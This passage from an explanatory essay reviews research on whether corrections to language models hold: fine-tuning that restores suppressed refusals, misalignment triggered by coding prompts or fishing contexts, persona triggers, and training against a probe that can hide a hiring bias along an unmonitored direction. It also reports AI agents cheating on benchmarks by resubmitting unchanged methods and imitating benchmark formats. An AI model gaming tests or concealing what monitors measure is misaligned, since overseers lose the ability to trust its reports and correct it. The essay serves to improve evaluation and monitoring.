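Ordinary training can undo the effect of a correction while leaving the weight edit that produced it almost intact. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to suppress refusals, which reduced the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. They then fine-tuned the models on a general dataset in which about 0.1 percent of the examples were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61 percent, although training had reversed less than 1 percent of the edit in every model. Someone who checked only the edited direction in the weights would have concluded that the edit was still working.

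Here fine-tuning restored a useful behaviour, but it could restore an unwanted prior in the same way. Whether it does seems to depend on what the later training rewards. After a different kind of training, with a reward model and other data, the refusal rate was still only 7 percent. Glass and colleagues also edited models to give shorter responses, a change that the general dataset did not directly oppose. The edit survived fine-tuning on that dataset in three models and largely disappeared in the other two.

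A correction can also hold in familiar contexts and fail in others, as when retrained versions of KataGo beat old adversaries but lost to new ones. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well. The test questions didn't resemble the insecure training data, however, so the correction may not hold on questions that do.

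Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers became very rare on the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 percent. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

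Mixing good and bad data from the start left a much larger gap. When the training data was 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversation, the misalignment rate was below 0.4 percent on standard questions but 22.3 percent with the coding prompt. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

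The shortcut experiments suggest why. If all the bad examples involve code and all the good ones are ordinary conversation, the rule "misbehave around code" fits the training data perfectly. Adding more ordinary conversation doesn't contradict this rule, just as a network that identifies stars by their position wouldn't learn their shape from more stars in the usual corners. Examples of good behaviour involving code would contradict it.

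A change of persona can also bring back a tendency. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity when a message has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave that identity 31 percent of the time. With the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1 percent of the time without a system prompt. Repeating the instruction after training brought the rate close to 100 percent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced substantial rates.

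Editing the weights afterwards may not remove the tendency either. None of the three edits Nadaf tried on misaligned models removed it.

### Training against the instrument

A probe can warn developers of an unwanted prior, so they might want to train the model until the warning disappears. Suppose that a probe measures how strongly a hiring model represents a career gap along the direction w. Developers could add a penalty to the usual loss:

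loss = task loss + λ·(w·h)²

The model can reduce this penalty by no longer representing the gap, which is what the developers want. But it can also represent the gap along another direction u, at right angles to w, and later layers can use u instead. Suppose the gap had a strength of 1 along w and lowered the score by 3. After retraining, it can have a strength of 1 along u and still lower the score by 3. The probe's reading then falls from 1 to 0, while every candidate gets the same score as before.

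The training data affects which solution is more likely. If past decisions in the data penalise career gaps, dropping the prior raises the task loss, but moving it to u does not once the later layers have adjusted. So the penalty can favour concealment even though nothing in the model intends it. Networks may already have some of what this move requires. After Gilg and colleagues removed Gemma's preference vector, they could still train a new probe to predict the model's preferences on familiar kinds of tasks.

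Behavioural tests can fail in the same way, as when Chen and colleagues' agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, which could raise the score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

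Preventative steering and concept ablation use a particular direction during training, although they don't directly reward a low reading. Checking the result with the same direction is therefore not an independent test. Developers need a measurement that wasn't used in the correction, such as a newly trained probe or a comparison of decisions on applications that differ only in the career gap. If a probe no longer detects the gap but the decisions still depend on it, the correction has changed the reading without changing the prior.

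A held-out check loses some of its independence each time it influences a choice. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they treated it as part of selection and used Petri as the final test. Developers who retrain a model because it failed the final test and then run that test again are selecting on it too.

Passing is also limited evidence. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 independent trials, its true rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.4 percent. But 800 answers to the same eight questions are not independent, and they provide no evidence about a fishing trip or a coding prompt. Held-out tests should therefore include contexts that resemble the original bad data, other personas and different system prompts. Developers also need to repeat these tests after any later fine-tuning, because Glass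 and colleagues' models regained a suppressed behaviour from data that hardly mentioned it.
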